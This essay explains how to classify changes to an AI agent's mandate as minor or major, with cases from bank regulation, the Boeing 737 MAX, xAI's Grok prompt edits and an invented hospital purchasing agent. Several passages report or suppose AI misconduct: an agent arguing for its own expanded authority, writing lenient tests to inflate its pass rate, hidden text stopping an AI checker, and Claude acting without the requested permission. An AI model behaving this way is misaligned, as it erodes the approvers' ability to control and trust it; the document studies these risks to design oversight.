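Many banks in the EU use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. The EU's Delegated Regulation 529/2014 required a bank to get permission for a change to a credit-risk model if the change would reduce its risk-weighted exposures by more than set numerical limits. Banks benefit when a change lowers the capital they must hold, so they had a reason to divide a large reduction into small ones that stayed within the limits. The regulation also prohibited banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones.

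Insurers have more say in which changes need approval. Under the EU's Solvency II Directive, an insurer writes a policy that defines major and minor changes to its model, and the supervisor approves the policy. The insurer then needs approval for major changes and for any change to the policy. Insurers commonly add up their minor changes and treat them as a major change when the total is large enough.

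A ban on splitting is hard to enforce on its own, because the bank can argue, often correctly, that each adjustment had its own justification. Adding up the minor changes avoids that argument. The insurers' arrangement also suits AI mandates because each organisation can choose limits that fit its own agent, but cannot loosen them without going back to the approvers.

### Six remedies compared

The table applies six possible remedies to the purchasing agent.

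| Remedy | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Compare each request with the last limit that the approvers agreed to | Splitting and drift, however slow | Growth in anything that the baseline does not record |
| Running total | Add up all the increases since the last full review | Splitting and drift, including increases that someone later reversed | Growth spread over things that have no common unit |
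| Time window | Require approval for more than 10% growth in any 90 days | Rapid splitting | Patient splitting and slow drift |
| Grouping | Judge requests with the same purpose as one | Splitting with a visible common purpose | Drift, and splitting by someone who hides the purpose |
| Expiry | The mandate lapses after a year | Drift of any kind, if the renewal is a real review | Everything that happens before the expiry date |
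| Hard ceiling | Software blocks spending above $30,000 a day | Every route past the ceiling | Growth below it, and effects that it does not measure |

A fixed baseline and a running total produce the same figure if a limit only goes up, but different figures if it goes up and down. Suppose staff raise the limit from $10,000 to $10,900, cut it back to $10,000, and raise it to $10,900 again. The increase is 9% measured against the baseline, but 18% as a running total. For spending, the baseline is more sensible, because the agent could never spend more than $10,900 in a day.

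For access to data, the running total is safer. An agent might get access to ten customer databases in turn, losing access to each before getting the next. It would never have access to more than one database beyond its baseline, but it could have copied all ten.

Time windows can still let large expansions through. Growth of 10% every 90 days comes to about 46% a year and nearly sevenfold in five years. If the window is a calendar quarter, someone can also make one increase on 31 March and another on 1 April. Windows are still useful for detecting problems, because a sudden run of requests may mean that someone is splitting a large change into small ones or has taken over an account.

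In 2020 Congress told the FAA to consider an expiry rule, a fixed time after which nobody could amend a type certificate. The FAA asked MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to study the idea. MITRE weighed the costs and benefits and did not recommend it, and the international authorities reached a similar conclusion. MITRE instead suggested identifying the standards most critical to safety and adjusting how far manufacturers can negotiate over each one.

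That conclusion doesn't carry over well to AI agents. An expired type certificate could force a manufacturer to recertify an aircraft almost from scratch, whereas renewing a mandate might take a few people several days. An agent's model and surroundings can also change more in a year than many aircraft do in ten. And expiry is the only one of the six remedies that makes people review an agent when nobody has proposed a change, which gives them a chance to notice assumptions that no longer hold.

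A hard ceiling makes the other remedies unnecessary if software enforces the limit and the limit measures the harm well. If the approvers set the ceiling at $30,000 and judged it as though the agent would spend all of that, they have already accepted growth to $28,127, and staff can raise the working limit as they like below the ceiling. But nobody can put a comparable number on the sensitivity of the data that an agent reads or the quality of its supervision, so the mandate needs a fixed baseline for these.

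### Adding a cumulative rule to the draft test

The draft test already groups related changes and protects the ceiling, and the mandate has an expiry date. Four more rules would deal with small expansions:

1. Measure every proposed change from the baseline. A minor change never moves the baseline.
2. When the approvers agree to a major change, move the baseline only for the parts of the mandate that they examined.
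3. Keep a separate copy of the mandate as it stood at the last full review. Order another full review when the cumulative expansion since then reaches a size that the approvers have set.
4. Record all changes in one place, whichever team makes them.

The third rule serves the same purpose as the reference type design. Without this rule, the approvers could agree to a 40% increase in one limit this month and a new data source the next, and never consider the agent as a whole.

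For the purchasing agent, the approvers could change the entry on the pre-approved list to let staff raise the limit to at most 50% above the baseline. They could also require a full review once the limit has doubled since the last one. If the manager still asks for 9% a month, the first four increases count as minor and bring the limit to $14,116. The fifth would bring it to $15,386, more than 50% above the baseline, so it goes to the approvers. If they agree, $15,386 becomes the new baseline. The ninth would bring the limit to $21,719, more than double the original $10,000, so it leads to a full review. The approvers are involved twice in the year and see the total increase both times.

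Some parts of a mandate are lists rather than numbers, so the approvers also need a way to measure how much those lists grow. A simple way is to count additions by kind. The approvers might allow five more internal repositories before another review, but require one for any new source of text that outsiders can write. The count will be crude, because one repository may matter more than 20 others, so the conditions for each pre-approved family should exclude the dangerous ones.

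An organisation that adopts these rules for an agent already in use should begin with a full review. Counting changes from the agent's present state would be easier, but it would mean approving all the earlier drift without examining it. Until the review is finished, the agent can carry on with its current work, but staff should not expand its mandate.

### Comparing a new AI model with the last release or the last full assessment

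AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether a new model needs a full assessment. They can compare it with the previous release or with the last model they assessed fully.

Suppose a developer releases a model every two months and requires a full assessment when a new model has more than 1.5 times the time horizon of the one it is compared with. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated, each release has about 1.47 times the horizon of the one before. If the developer compared each model with the previous release, it would never have to do a full assessment, even though the horizon would grow tenfold in a year. Comparing each model with the last fully assessed one would lead to an assessment at every second release, when the horizon has grown 2.2-fold.

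More frequent releases make the first method weaker. With monthly releases, each step is only 1.2-fold, so the first method would never require an assessment, even if the developer lowered the threshold from 1.5 to 1.3. Releasing more often changes little under the second method, because the developer still has to assess a model when total growth passes 1.5-fold.

Anthropic's current test compares a new model with every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed, so a series of unremarkable releases does not change the baseline. The condition suggested earlier for pre-approving a new model in a company's own agent works the same way, because it measures the margin from the model the approvers last reviewed.

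Behaviour can drift as well as capability, and comparing each version only with the one before it can miss gradual drift. In the earlier test with 200 replayed requests, suppose the fully assessed version wrongly grants 10, and each of the next five versions wrongly grants four more than the one before. Each increase of four could be due to chance, but the total rise from 10 to 30 is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The company should therefore keep the results from the last fully assessed version and compare every later version with them.

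A fixed comparison reveals the combined effect of several changes only if somebody tests for that effect. For example, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it shipped a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. In a full review, reviewers should therefore repeat the old tests and also consider which new ones the agent needs.

### Whether everything eventually becomes major

One objection to a fixed baseline is that an agent will move so far from it that every further change needs approval. The approvers would then have to read trivial requests, which the trigger was supposed to prevent.

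With a 10% threshold and twelve monthly increases of 9%, the first increase would be minor and the other eleven major if the baseline never moved. If each approval moves the baseline, six are major. With the wider allowance described above, the approvers are involved only twice.

The answer therefore depends on people carrying out the approvals and full reviews that move the baseline. If a full review is very burdensome, the organisation will postpone it and requests will pile up. This is part of what the aviation committee feared about the reference type design. If a full review is too easy, a team that wants more room to expand the mandate can just ask for one, and resetting the baseline will mean very little.

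Repeated full reviews can also let an agent's power grow in large steps. If the approvers double the agent's limit at each yearly review, it will be 32 times as high after five years. Nobody has evaded the rule, since the approvers considered the whole mandate each time, but the previous year's limit may have influenced them too much. They can guard against this by reviewing the agent's history since its first mandate and asking whether they would give the present mandate to a new agent today. The FAA had a similar aim in 2000, when it wanted a heavily modified aircraft to be about as safe as a comparable new one.

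### Whether the line is arbitrary

Another objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If the approvers must consider growth of 51% but not of 49%, the rule treats two nearly identical cases differently, and nobody can show that the danger begins at 50%.

Aviation has many such lines. In the early 1950s somebody converted a popular single-engine light aeroplane into a twin-engine model without a new type certificate. The conversion made the aircraft much more complex and greatly affected its handling, so the authorities began to require a new certificate for any change in the number of engines. When small auxiliary jets appeared in the 1960s, the FAA had to decide which of them counted as engines, and it excluded any with less than 50% of the thrust of a main engine.

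The 50% line was arbitrary, but manufacturers and officials could apply it without an argument. The FAA had to grant many exemptions from the rule based on the number of engines, even though that rule looks less arbitrary because an aircraft has either one engine or two. A line that follows an obvious physical difference can still be a poor guide to how much people need to recheck.

How much an arbitrary threshold matters depends on what each increase is compared with. Suppose staff compare each 9% increase with the previous limit. The approvers see every increase if the threshold is 8.9% and none if it is 9.1%, so a tiny, indefensible difference decides whether there is any control. If staff compare each new limit with a fixed baseline instead, choosing a threshold of 40% rather than 50% means that the approvers see the fourth increase rather than the fifth, so a badly placed threshold makes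 their review a month early or a month late.

The approvers can also have a reason for where they set the threshold. A company that could easily absorb a $15,000 loss, but would have to delay wages after losing $25,000, has good reason to review the spending limit at some point between the two, although the exact figure is still a matter of convention. A percentage borrowed from another organisation has no such basis. The aviation committee argued against a single threshold for thrust or weight by citing a Cessna business jet that had grown by up to 87% on these measures and Airbus's single-aisle family, which had grown by about 30%. In the committee's view, neither had needed an almost complete reassessment.

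Where a quantity has a natural break, the approvers should use it as the threshold. The first payment to a new kind of recipient and the first action that nobody checks are both changes in kind. Under the draft test, they count as major and no percentage threshold applies, unless the approvers have cleared them in advance.

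## Who sorts the changes, and what to do in an emergency

Changes labeled minor skip the approvers, so whoever assigns the labels can in effect approve any expansion of the AI system's mandate alone. If that person wrongly labels a change minor, it takes effect without the approval it should have needed from several people.

Most wrong labels are probably honest mistakes. A team that wants a new tool has spent weeks thinking about its benefits, and would lose a week by calling the change major. When a question on the form is ambiguous, the team will naturally choose the reading that lets work continue.

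### Four ways to divide the work

| Who sorts | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer | Fast, and the proposer knows the change best | The proposer gains from the "minor" label |
| The proposer, with a second person confirming | Catches carelessness cheaply | A close colleague may share the proposer's view |
| An independent office | Has no stake in the change | Slow, and may not understand the technical details |
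| The proposer, but any approver may call a change in | The approvers can correct a wrong label themselves | Works only if they see a list of minor changes in time |

Suppose an organisation makes 50 major changes a year, and proposers label one in five of them as minor. Ten major changes then never reach the approvers. If a second person checks every "minor" label and also misses one in five, two get through, assuming the two people's mistakes are independent. Their mistakes won't be independent if the second person reads only the proposer's description, because anything missing from it misleads them both. The second person should therefore compare the old and new mandates directly.

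Calling changes in takes little time. In this example, proposers label 260 changes a year as minor, or five a week. If three approvers each spend a minute on every one, each spends a little over four hours a year. Even if each has only a 30% chance of noticing a wrong label, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them will. But any one approver must be able to call a change in alone, because the chance would fall to 22% if two had to agree.

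Most organisations could combine these arrangements. The proposer answers the factual questions in the trigger, someone outside the team confirms each "minor" label, and the change waits two working days so that any approver can call it in for review. A "major" label needs no confirmation. If the two disagree, the answer counts as "not sure", which makes the change major under the draft test.

### The 737 MAX

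In American aviation, the proposer does much of the sorting. According to the FAA's *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, a manufacturer changing its own certified design must determine whether the change is major or minor. It may be able to approve a minor change itself. For the higher grades of change described earlier, the manufacturer proposes a classification and the FAA decides. The FAA also authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do certification work on the agency's behalf.

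The Boeing 737 MAX, certified in March 2017, was the twelfth model derived from a 1967 design. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of how MCAS grew. In the original design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds, in conditions that airliners don't normally meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots later found that the aircraft handled poorly when it was close to stalling at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign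 that let MCAS act at those speeds too. The maximum movement rose to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit.

That limit applied to each activation, and MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing had built a more restricted version for an air force tanker. That version could move the stabiliser only once per activation, used at least two sensors to measure the angle of the aircraft's nose to the airflow, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick. The MAX version relied on one sensor.

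The enlargement of MCAS did not lead to a new safety assessment. According to AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*, an FAA spokesman explained that it "did not affect the most critical phase of flight", which the agency took to be cruising at higher speeds. The decision whether to reassess therefore depended on a prediction about where the danger lay. If it had depended on a question of fact, such as whether MCAS could now do anything that the earlier assessment had excluded, the answer would have been yes for both speed and movement.

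### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing had presented MCAS as a small matter from the start. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing described it as a minor modification and gave it two lines in the 482 slides it showed the FAA in May 2012. In June 2013 Boeing employees recorded a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to call it an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, when talking to outsiders. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan. Boeing told the committee that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS, but the committee replied that this covered only internal use.

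The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing says it told the agency many times that it had expanded MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the new version during test flights. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) describes a timeline by the transport department's inspector general, who found that Boeing did not submit documents detailing the change.

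About three hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

The FAA was also delegating more of the work to Boeing, including 79 of the 91 certification plans by November 2016. It had originally kept approval of the stabiliser's safety analysis, but gave that to Boeing in December, nine months after the redesign. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, found that the certification plans and some safety documents had not been updated to describe the low-speed role. The review team believed that if the FAA had been fully informed, it would probably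 have asked for a special paper on MCAS, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' other controls.

In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from the single sensor set off MCAS on two flights, more than 20 times on the first and four times on the second. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The Columbian reports that the FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash. Several of its certification engineers said they had not seen a full picture of how the system worked before then.

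Better sorting might not have prevented the crashes. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing's assessment of the danger depended on assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise and correct a fault. Those assumptions followed FAA guidance, and a full review could have accepted them too. The House committee also had some 600,000 pages of records to search, and warnings in emails are easier to recognise after an accident. Still, one exchange from June 2016 is hard to dismiss. An engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activations were a safety or certification issue, and a colleague answered "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

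A draft FAA review found no "noncompliances", and the Department of Transportation's inspector general's office concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The office criticised that process, partly because the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA lacked independence. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one.

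The people who sort changes to an AI agent's mandate should receive every revision to a proposal, including any made after the review has begun. If a team asks for a tool with a $200 limit and raises the limit to $800 while the approvers are reading, the sorting should start again.

### How the law changed the sorting

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in 2020, requires manufacturers of large aircraft to give the FAA "safety critical information", even about work that the agency has delegated to them. The term covers any system that, like MCAS, changes the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. It also covers handling that meets the rules only because software such as MCAS corrects it. Manufacturers must also disclose any new information or change that would materially alter what they have submitted.

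Under the FAA's 2023 policy, a change that would materially alter safety-critical information can't be classed as minor, so the manufacturer may no longer approve it alone. The policy gives FAA staff and the companies that act for the agency six months to update their procedures. According to Fierce Electronics, the FAA followed the policy in November with guidance on how to identify safety-critical information.

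The manufacturer still sorts its own changes, but it has less freedom when a change concerns something on the list. It can still argue about what "materially" means, because the word is as vague as "appreciable". For a case like MCAS, the duty to disclose probably matters more than how the change is labelled, because Boeing expanded the system while the FAA was already reviewing its application.

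Approvers of an AI mandate could borrow the part about software corrections. Suppose a support agent sometimes promises refunds that it shouldn't, and the approvers accept this only because a filter blocks those messages. Their approval then depends on the filter, so any change to it should go to them, even if the team that maintains the filter has never worked on the agent.

### Whether the AI system can sort its own changes

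An AI agent could fill in the form faster than any employee. It already has the proposed change and may have better information than anyone about which permissions its task needs. But it would be sorting its own request, which raises the same problems as when any other proposer does so, as well as additional ones.

Zhang and Zhang argue that if a system grants whatever authority an agent claims to need, the agent can help justify expanding its own authority. This can go wrong even if the agent isn't seeking power, because in their threat model an attacker can alter the agent's memory or the text it reads. An attacker who can make the agent believe it needs network access could also make it request that access and give a convincing reason.

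The same objection applies to evidence. Suppose the coding agent's team wants to raise the agent's limit from 30 proposals a day to 60, because 98% of its proposals pass their tests. If the agent wrote many of those tests, the figure depends partly on how demanding it made them. The approvers therefore need some evidence the agent can't manufacture. For example, engineers could write new tests for a random sample of past proposals and run them on a machine the agent can't access.

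Anthropic expects this problem to grow. Once AI can automate research, AI systems might produce much of the analysis behind risk assessments. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that developers then examine carefully whether much of the key evidence is suspect.

But keeping AI out of the sorting altogether would be wasteful. An AI system can compare the full text of every old and new mandate without tiring, and no approver has time to do that. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its internal development logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems.

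The safest arrangement is to let the AI system raise a change's label from minor to major but never lower it. In the example above, proposers labelled 260 changes as minor, but ten of them were major. Suppose an AI checker flags seven of those ten and, by mistake, 10% of the 250 that really were minor. A person then has to review 32 changes. At ten minutes each, that takes a little over five hours a year and recovers seven major changes. If the checker could also relabel major changes as minor, and did so wrongly 5% of the time, it would mislabel two of the 40 major changes that proposers had labelled correctly.

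The checker should run on a different model from the agent and should not follow instructions in the proposals it reads. Hidden text in a proposal might still stop it from raising a flag. The change would then keep the label that people gave it, so the organisation would be no worse off than without the checker, unless staff sorted changes less carefully because they expected the checker to find their mistakes.

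### Matching the approvers to the change

Different major changes can need different groups of approvers. Suppose approvers judge independently, and each accepts 40% of bad changes and 95% of good ones.

| Approvers who must all agree | Chance that a bad change passes | Chance that a good change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 90% |
| 3 | 6% | 86% |
| 5 | 1% | 77% |

Five approvers stop nearly all bad changes but also refuse almost a quarter of the good ones. That may be worthwhile for a change that could ruin the company, but it is hard to justify for a new data source. Real approvers talk to each other and read the same documents, so adding more of them helps less than these figures suggest. Choosing people with different knowledge and interests probably helps more than adding another manager from the same department.

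Anthropic's policy has such tiers. It divides decisions among the chief executive, the safety officer (called the Responsible Scaling Officer), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a regular risk report is adequate, and what this means for developing or deploying models | The chief executive and the safety officer, who then inform the board and the trust |
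| Whether to approve a report that relies heavily on comparison with other developers' risks | The board and the trust must also agree |
| Whether to change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the safety officer |
| Whether the public version of a report omits too much for outsiders to judge it | Any one of the four can decide that it does |
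| Whether to commission an extra external review | The trust can require one |

The last two rows resemble the power to call a change in. Anthropic must obtain an external review if the report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version omits too much. The chief executive can't prevent this by insisting that the public version is good enough, because the board or the trust can decide otherwise. The trust also approves the choice of reviewers.

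The second row has a weakness. The safety officer makes judgement calls about the policy's meaning, so the officer decides whether the comparison with other developers plays a "major role". But the officer is also one of the two people whose decision the board and the trust would be checking. Both bodies receive the report and can object to the officer's classification, but only after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. An organisation that copies these tiers should let the higher group see a proposal before the lower one acts, and take over the decision if necessary.

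For the purchasing agent, a company could let the team's manager make minor changes. Ordinary major changes could require approval from three people, one each from finance, security and the department that receives the goods. Raising the ceiling could also require a board member's approval. More tiers would give people more boundaries to argue about.

### Changing the trigger

The draft test counts any loosening of the test itself as a major change. Without that rule, a manager who could edit the test without anyone else's approval could expand the agent's powers in any way in two steps. For example, the manager could add "new payment tools" to the list of minor changes and then give the agent a payment tool. The approvers would see neither step, because the first gives the agent no new power and the second now counts as minor.

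The trigger is therefore only as strong as the procedure for changing it. If five people must agree to raise the ceiling but two can rewrite the definition of a ceiling, two people are enough to raise it. Changing the trigger should require at least the approvers needed for the most serious change it controls.

The same applies to the list of approvers. If three people must agree to every major change but the chief executive can replace any of them overnight, the chief executive can get any change through by appointing people who will agree. To prevent this, the rules could let new approvers decide only on proposals made after their appointment, and could require the remaining approvers to consent to each appointment.

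Anthropic's July 2026 policy was its fifth version in less than five months. Some revisions added oversight, such as the one in April that gave the trust the power to request external reviews. But in July Anthropic reduced the number of employees it promised to show fully unredacted risk reports, from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 people, because some of the information was very sensitive. The board must approve each revision, and the company must publish it, with a record of what changed, no later than the day it takes effect.

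Publication lets outsiders notice when rules are loosened but doesn't prevent it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February 2026 revision, points out that Anthropic has always been able to revise the policy, including its key commitments. That flexibility is hard to avoid when a threshold can go out of date in months. Approvers of an AI mandate must also be able to correct a bad trigger, but they should compare each new version of the triggers with the one in force at the last full review, as they do for the mandate itself.

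### Changes that nobody sorts

All these arrangements depend on a change reaching the person who sorts it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to users. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it violated the company's policies. Whoever made the change had circumvented xAI's existing review process for changes to the instructions.

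It was the second such incident in three months. In February an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI co-founder said the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone at the company to confirm it. Users found the instruction because they could read Grok's instructions, and xAI then removed it.

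Neither change gave Grok a new tool or permission. An organisation that considered only permissions might have called both minor, even though each changed what a very widely used system told people. If an agent can also act, one new line of instructions could change how it uses all the permissions it already has.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and invited comments on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, and a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that automated systems miss.

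The extra checks are the most important of these, because publication and monitoring reveal a bad change only after it has reached users. Publication also helps only if the published text is the one in use. A company can enforce the rule in software by having the live system reject any instructions that lack the required signatures. Then neither an employee in a hurry nor someone who has stolen that employee's password can skip the review. Administrators of the signing software could still bypass the review, so none of them should be able to change the software alone.

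### An emergency route

Requiring approval from several people will sometimes block a change that an organisation urgently needs. If there is no legitimate way to make the change, somebody will keep a way to bypass the requirement, and people will soon use it for ordinary work too. IT departments handle urgent cases through emergency changes, but those usually restore a failed service, whereas an emergency change to a mandate may give an agent power it has never had.

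Most emergencies call for reducing the agent's power. If an agent starts sending customers the wrong invoices, any employee on duty should be able to stop it without approval, because stopping it only narrows its mandate. Restarting it counts as an emergency only if the stoppage is doing serious damage.

Some requests for an urgent expansion are genuine. Suppose the coding agent has written a repair for a fault that is costing the company $4,000 an hour, and the only engineers who can release it are unreachable. Waiting 12 hours for the usual three approvers would cost $48,000, plus $900 for their time. Two people on call could decide in half an hour, which would cost $2,150, including the delay and their time. Suppose also that a full review has an 85% chance of preventing any harm from the expansion and the short one has a 50% chance. The short review is then better than none if the expected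 harm is above $4,300. The full review is better than the short one only if the expected harm is above about $134,000.

A route for such cases could have these rules:

1. Two people from a published rota must agree, and neither may be the person asking. The agent can't declare an emergency.
2. The permission names one effect, one resource and one purpose, such as releasing a particular repair to a particular service.
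3. Software removes the permission after a fixed time, for example four hours, or as soon as the task is finished.
4. The permission can't change the trigger, the list of approvers, the logs or the software that enforces the mandate. It must also stay below an emergency ceiling that the approvers set in advance.
5. The usual approvers receive a notice at once and review the case within three working days.

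Emergency permissions have to expire automatically, because once the crisis is over nobody has a pressing reason to remove them, and the agent may by then be using them for useful work. Renewals need a limit for the same reason. Granting a four-hour permission six times a day would amount to a permanent expansion, so the usual approvers should have to approve a second renewal.

Removing the permission doesn't undo what the agent did with it. The agent may have copied data, created accounts or stored a note in its memory saying that releases no longer need an engineer. The later review should check for such leftovers and establish whether the emergency was real, but it should leave the baseline unchanged. If the company wants the agent to release repairs regularly, the team has to propose that as an ordinary major change, and one successful release in an emergency is only weak evidence for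 it.

Fraudsters also often claim urgency, because they know people check less when told to hurry. The two people on call should confirm the problem from a source that neither the agent nor the person asking controls, such as the service's own error records. If they can't do that within the half hour, they can still switch off the service or go back to its previous version while someone wakes the approvers.

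## Testing the rule on a year of changes

A trigger is easier to judge when it is applied to one agent over a whole year. The hospital group in this example and its figures are invented. The group uses an AI agent to buy supplies such as gloves, syringes and dressings for ten hospitals. The finance director, the head of IT security and a senior nurse who represents the wards must all agree to any major change. They have just completed a full review and recorded this mandate.

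| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted effects | Order supplies from listed suppliers and pay for them |
| Resources and limits | £20,000 a day at each of ten sites |
| Tools | Stock database, ordering tool and payment tool, at named versions |
| Data | Stock levels, prices and past orders; no patient records |
| Power to delegate | None |
| Users and places | Ward managers at ten general hospitals |
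| Supervision | One of three buyers confirms any order that takes the day's spending with one supplier at one site above £5,000 |
| Expiry | One year after the full review |
| Conditions that end the approval | Someone other than staff can write text that the agent reads; a buyer has to confirm more than 40 orders a day; money can go to a bank account that finance has not checked |

The supervision entry adds up the day's orders because the agent could otherwise avoid confirmation by splitting one £9,800 order into two of £4,900. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Contract splitting* (2025) warns about staff who split purchases to stay below the thresholds for formal procurement, and recommends adding up what each supplier receives over a financial year.

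### The trigger on one page

The group has adapted the earlier draft test to its own agent:

1. Treat requests that serve the same purpose as one change.
2. The change is major if the answer to any of these questions is "yes" or "not sure":
   - Would the limit at any site, the number of sites, or the total of all the site limits be more than 25% above its figure at the last full review?
   - Could the agent have a new kind of effect, or send money or information to someone new?
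   - Would any of the conditions that end the approval come about?
   - Would the change loosen a confirmation, a log, the pre-approved list or this trigger?
3. If every answer is "no", the change is minor, provided that it only narrows the mandate, affects nothing on which the approval depends, or is on the pre-approved list.
4. Every other change is major.
5. If a change would pass a 25% mark, the approvers carry out a full review before they decide, and a board member must also agree.
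6. In an emergency, two people on call can grant a permission worth up to £50,000, which expires within four hours.

The pre-approved list covers raising the site limits by up to 10% and adding general hospitals that belong to the group. It also covers new versions of the model from the same provider, if they stay within a set margin of capability and pass a test on past orders.

| Change | Class | Reason | Who decides |
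|---|---|---|---|
| January: raise each site's limit by 10%, to £22,000 | Minor | Pre-approved; the total has grown by 10% | Purchasing manager |
| February: switch to a newer model | Minor | It meets the pre-approved conditions | Purchasing manager |
| March: add a tool for messaging suppliers | Major | The agent could send information out, and suppliers could write text that it reads | The three approvers |
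| April: raise each site's limit by 10%, to £24,200 | Minor | Pre-approved; the total has grown by 21% | Purchasing manager |
| May: update the payment tool | Major | A new input lets the agent choose the bank account | The three approvers |
| June: add two hospitals | Major | The total would have grown by 45% | The three approvers and a board member, after a full review |
| August: let the agent start a sub-agent that forecasts demand | Major | The mandate allows no delegation | The three approvers |
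| September: confirm orders only above £10,000 | Major | It loosens a check | The three approvers |
| October: buy an extra £50,000 of syringes after a recall | Major, by the emergency route | It exceeds the site limits | Two people on call; the three approvers review it afterwards |
| November: cut one site's limit to £15,000 | Minor | It only narrows the mandate | Purchasing manager |

Six of the ten changes need more than the purchasing manager's decision. The share would be much lower in a real year, because the example leaves out hundreds of trivial changes, such as corrected product codes.

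### Growth in several fields at once

The trigger's 25% limit takes effect in June, when the team asks to add two hospitals.

| Point in the year | Limit per site | Sites | Total per day | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last full review | £20,000 | 10 | £200,000 | – |
| After January | £22,000 | 10 | £220,000 | 10% |
| After April | £24,200 | 10 | £242,000 | 21% |
| June's request | £24,200 | 12 | £290,400 | 45% |

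If the group checked each field separately, it would find that the limit had grown by 21% and the number of sites by 20%. Both are below 25%, so all three expansions would count as minor. The agent could then spend £90,400 a day more than at the last full review, and the approvers would not have considered any of that increase.

When quantities multiply, so does their growth. If one grows by a fraction g₁ and another by g₂, their product grows by

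(1 + g₁)(1 + g₂) − 1.

A 25% limit on each of two fields therefore allows the total to grow by 56%, and the same limit on each of three fields allows 95%. The order of the requests affects only which one goes to the approvers. If the two hospitals had come first, January's increase would have taken the total past £250,000.

The growth also affects supervision. Suppose each buyer confirmed 30 orders a day at the last full review, and confirmations rise in line with the total. The higher limit or the two hospitals alone would raise that to about 36. Together they raise it to almost 44, above the 40 that the approvers allowed for. The approvers notice this in the full review and agree to the new hospitals only if the group hires a fourth buyer, which lowers the figure to about 33.

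The team could have avoided the referral by first cutting every site's limit to £20,800, because the limits for 12 sites would then total £249,600. Software could also stop all orders once the group had spent £250,000 in a day. This safeguard would be reasonable for a chain of shops, but it could leave a hospital without syringes on a busy day.

### What the approvers decide

An easily overlooked risk of the messaging tool is that a supplier could learn a hospital has two days' stock left and raise its price. The approvers let the agent send three fixed messages, such as a request for a delivery date, and route the replies to a buyer. They accept the payment tool's update once an engineer has locked the new input, so that the agent still can't choose the bank account.

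*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, ordered from those with no side effects to those that extend the agent's own abilities. The last class, "amplifying", includes creating sub-agents. But the forecasting sub-agent can only read stock records, so the approvers agree to it and pre-approve other read-only sub-agents that use the same model and data.

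They refuse the request for fewer confirmations. In the previous six months, buyers confirmed 1,500 orders that would have gone through unchecked under the proposed threshold, and corrected 45 of them, mostly for wrong quantities. Each correction saved about £2,000. The confirmations took two minutes each, or 50 hours in total, and prevented about £90,000 of mistaken spending.

October's emergency might not need a change of mandate, because a buyer can phone the supplier and order the syringes. The agent needs the permission only because the recall happens on a Saturday, when 12 hospitals are short of syringes and one buyer is on duty. The permission covers syringes from one listed supplier and leaves the baseline unchanged.

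Even November's reduction needs care. Suppose the agent has queued an £18,000 order when the site's limit falls to £15,000. If the payment software checks only that somebody once authorised the order, it will still make the payment. Shajari proposes giving each state of an agent's authority a version number, so that software can reject an action authorised under an older version.

The baseline stays at £24,200 after the cut, so the manager could later restore the limit without asking the approvers. That is sensible if the manager cut the limit because a ward had closed for repairs. If the manager cut it because the agent had been ordering badly, the approvers should lower the baseline too.

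### Checking the record against the software

Before testing the trigger, an organisation should check that its software enforces the mandate. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes a simple method, in which researchers gave commercial agents a permission, asked them to do tasks under each possible setting, then withdrew the permission and tried again. Claude created an email draft without asking, although it was set to ask every time, and the researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. In another case, an old task kept its permission to delete files when the user restarted it, although a warning had suggested that starting a new task would end the permission.

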